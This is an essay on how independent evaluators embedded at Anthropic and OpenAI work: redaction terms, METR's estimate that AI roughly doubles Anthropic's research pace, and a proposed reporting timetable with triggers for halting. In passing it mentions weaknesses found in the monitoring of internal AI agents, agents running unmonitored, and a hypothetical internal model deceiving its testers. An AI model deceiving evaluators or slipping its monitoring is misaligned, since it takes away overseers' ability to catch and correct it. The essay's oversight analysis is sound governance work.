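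From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate of Anthropic's progress, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and went through internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

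The doubling they reported is a judgement based on several kinds of evidence, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index Anthropic uses to combine benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that this score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

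When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

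Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions included key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help rival developers move faster.

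This reason is fair, because a rival that learned which research methods were working best could copy them, and the risk that METR was studying would then grow at two companies. But the same reason could justify redacting almost any good evidence on this subject, and Anthropic alone decided how far to apply it. Nobody outside the two organisations can tell whether a redaction protects a training method or Anthropic's reputation.

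METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing material, which makes the result much more useful. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In its earlier report on four developers, METR had said that, except where noted, nothing redacted had mattered to its conclusions. One possible reason for the change is that METR got deeper access this time, and the deeper an evaluator looks, the more of what it finds will be a trade secret. If so, better access will often make reports harder to check.

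Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there was no finding to suppress. The public knows about this only because METR disclosed it. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has also acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

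### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic sounded less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

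"Not yet by a factor of 2" resembles the inspector's "needs maintenance", because it leaves out that the company was almost at the threshold and might have crossed it. Nobody lied, and the statement may even be correct.

The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that, from her reading, it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.)

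METR had already shown in the spring that it would criticise Anthropic in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that the risk was very low. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had appeared since, and a review that reported only this conclusion would have read as an endorsement. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, so readers can see what Anthropic first got wrong.

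### OpenAI's publication terms

OpenAI's assessors have accepted different limits. The company's protocols for embedded assessments cover redaction, delays before publication, and how assessors can use what employees tell them. The table compares the terms for two of OpenAI's assessors with those for METR's November work at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
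|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can have removed | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
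| Further limit | None announced | Employees' statements need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic's terms for the METR team that arrived in October are somewhat better for the evaluator. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the company can't veto METR's publications, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

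The ban on publishing results about internal models seriously restricts Transluce, because those models are a large part of the reason to work inside a lab. If Transluce found that a released model deceives its testers in 1% of cases and an internal one does so in 8%, it could publish only the 1% figure. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would see both, because it gets the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce can also bring that committee disputes over redactions or access.

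Some delay before publication is reasonable. If an evaluator finds a way to switch off a company's monitoring, publishing it the same day would help anyone who wanted to switch it off. Software security researchers have faced this problem for decades. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used programs, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes whether or not it has been fixed. Without a deadline, a company could keep a finding quiet by not fixing the problem.

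The rule for employees' statements is stranger, because Apollo can't publish information from its discussions with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

This rule has some merit, because employees misremember things and exaggerate, and they will talk more freely over lunch if they know that a careless remark won't appear in a report. But suppose an engineer mentions that monitoring was off for a weekend in October. To use the remark, Apollo has to find evidence in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it, which would reveal that somebody had talked. If OpenAI refuses, readers learn only that there was something it wouldn't confirm. A better rule would give the company two weeks to confirm the statement or rebut it with evidence. If it did neither, the evaluator could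 publish the statement as unconfirmed, without identifying the speaker.

Apollo has already used its right to describe the limits of its work. In early December, less than three weeks after the pilot was announced, its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

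This is partly encouraging, because an evaluator that charges for its work criticised the company in public while its team was still there. But no independent body has the power to decide who is right and to widen the access if Apollo is.

### Who has to act on a bad finding

Apollo warned in September that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions about AI development. The companies currently have almost complete control over those decisions.

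OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the clearest example of a body that must at least read an unfavorable report. It can order the company to hold back a model, a power Delaware's attorney general insisted on when OpenAI restructured in 2025. But its members sit on the board of the foundation that controls the company, and if they don't act on a report, they don't have to explain why publicly.

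People outside the companies have had trouble getting answers to their questions. Anthropic, for example, wouldn't give the British parliamentary committee the passages redacted from METR's report. Mowshowitz has endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. A subpoena would get the evidence to people with the power to legislate, but it would take months, and congressional offices have a reputation for leaking.

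Companies sometimes act on their own. Anthropic has delayed its next large training run until at least January 2027 and now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research, EconoTimes reported on December 4. METR's findings may have contributed to these decisions. But no law required them, and Anthropic could shorten the 14-day wait whenever a competitor pulled ahead.

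Someone also has to check that a promised repair happened. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The patches may be excellent, but a company's assurance that it fixed a problem doesn't replace an inspection.

### Whether a government should be able to say no

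Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law that would go much further than embedded evaluators. Developers would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The emergency power in ARI's plan would serve a similar purpose.

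Other schemes give testers time with a model but no power to block its release. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a company can release its model after that period whatever the testers found. But that same month the Commerce Department used a separate power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

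The FDA uses both approaches for drugs. A company may start testing a new drug in people 30 days after it applies, unless the agency objects, but it can't sell the drug until the agency approves it. If the agency does nothing, perhaps because it has too few staff, a dangerous trial can go ahead under the first rule, and a good drug can be kept off the market under the second.

Opponents of a power to block have several good arguments. A government could use it against a company that had annoyed the president. A wrong decision would give foreign developers an advantage. And rules that a rich company can manage may put a small one out of business. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture". Amodei's company could afford to comply, but it would also be among the first that the government could block,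 which makes the charge less convincing.

The waits could also add up. A developer that trained four much stronger models in a year and waited 75 days after each would spend 300 days of that year unable to use its newest model for research. Amodei may intend this, since the plan is meant to slow development, but it is a far bigger change than "60 to 90 days" suggests.

Those who want a veto reply that a deadline won't stop a company that has decided to go ahead, because the company only has to wait 30 days. A deadline before release also comes too late for anything that goes wrong during training or internal use, as the Hugging Face attack did. The Silicon Valley Bank case suggests that officials who can act whenever they like will wait for more evidence.

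I find the case for a power to block stronger, but evaluators shouldn't hold it. The election monitors Kelley studied were more lenient when a harsh verdict might have had bad consequences. An evaluator who knew that one sentence in a report would halt a billion-dollar training run would feel the same pressure, and the company would dispute every log. It would be better for evaluators to establish the facts and a public agency to decide whether to block, with a quick appeal to a court.

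The default could then depend on what the evaluators found. If they had the access they needed and found nothing serious, the company could proceed after 30 days even if the agency never reviewed their findings. If they reported a serious problem, the company would have to wait until the agency approved. An understaffed agency would delay only companies with a problem to fix.

### A reporting rule for AI labs

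A contract could adopt most of the following timetable now, with the board's safety committee as the recipient. The agency's part needs a law.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before work starts | The evaluator publishes its questions and the access it has been promised |
| Within a week of any change | The evaluator publishes which question or access was dropped, and who dropped it |
| Same day, for an urgent danger | The evaluator tells the company, the safety committee and the agency |
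| Day 0, when the assessment ends | All three get the full report at the same moment |
| Day 14 | The company returns corrections and proposed redactions, with a reason for each |
| Day 30 | The evaluator publishes, leaving out only unrepaired security flaws, for at most another 60 days |
| Day 60 | The company publishes what it has fixed, and the evaluator says which fixes it has checked |

Sending the full report to everyone at once means nobody can negotiate over the wording before the safety committee has seen it. If the company and the evaluator disagree about a redaction, someone with no stake in the company should read the passage and decide within the two weeks before publication.

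In the published report, inspectors should give each of the company's safety claims one of four results: supported, unsupported, contradicted, or impossible to assess. They should also state how much of the evidence behind each result is missing from the public version. In METR's spring review, the claim "the risk is very low" would have been supported by the evidence as a whole, but the claim "our report shows that the risk is very low" would have been unsupported.

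Four events should then trigger action without anyone having to call a meeting.

- If an evaluator contradicts a claim about a safeguard, the company suspends whatever the safeguard was protecting until the evaluator has checked the repair. For example, if some agents turn out to be running without monitoring, those agents stop. The rest of the company carries on.
- If an evaluator finds the same fault a second time, it goes to the safety committee, even if the company corrected it on the spot both times.
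- After a third time, the agency has ten days to order a halt or publish its reasons for not doing so.
- If a claim is impossible to assess because the company withheld access it had promised, the claim counts as contradicted.

The last of these would have given OpenAI a strong reason to settle its dispute with Apollo quickly. It could also tempt an evaluator to demand endless access and fail the company for refusing, so only access promised at the start should count.

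A law with a numerical threshold must also specify which part of an estimate to compare with it. Suppose a law triggers a review when AI doubles the pace of a company's research. METR's estimate from Anthropic's benchmark index was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A law that used the top of the interval would trigger a review, while one that used the central estimate would not. A legislature can reasonably choose either, but it has to choose before anyone knows the result.
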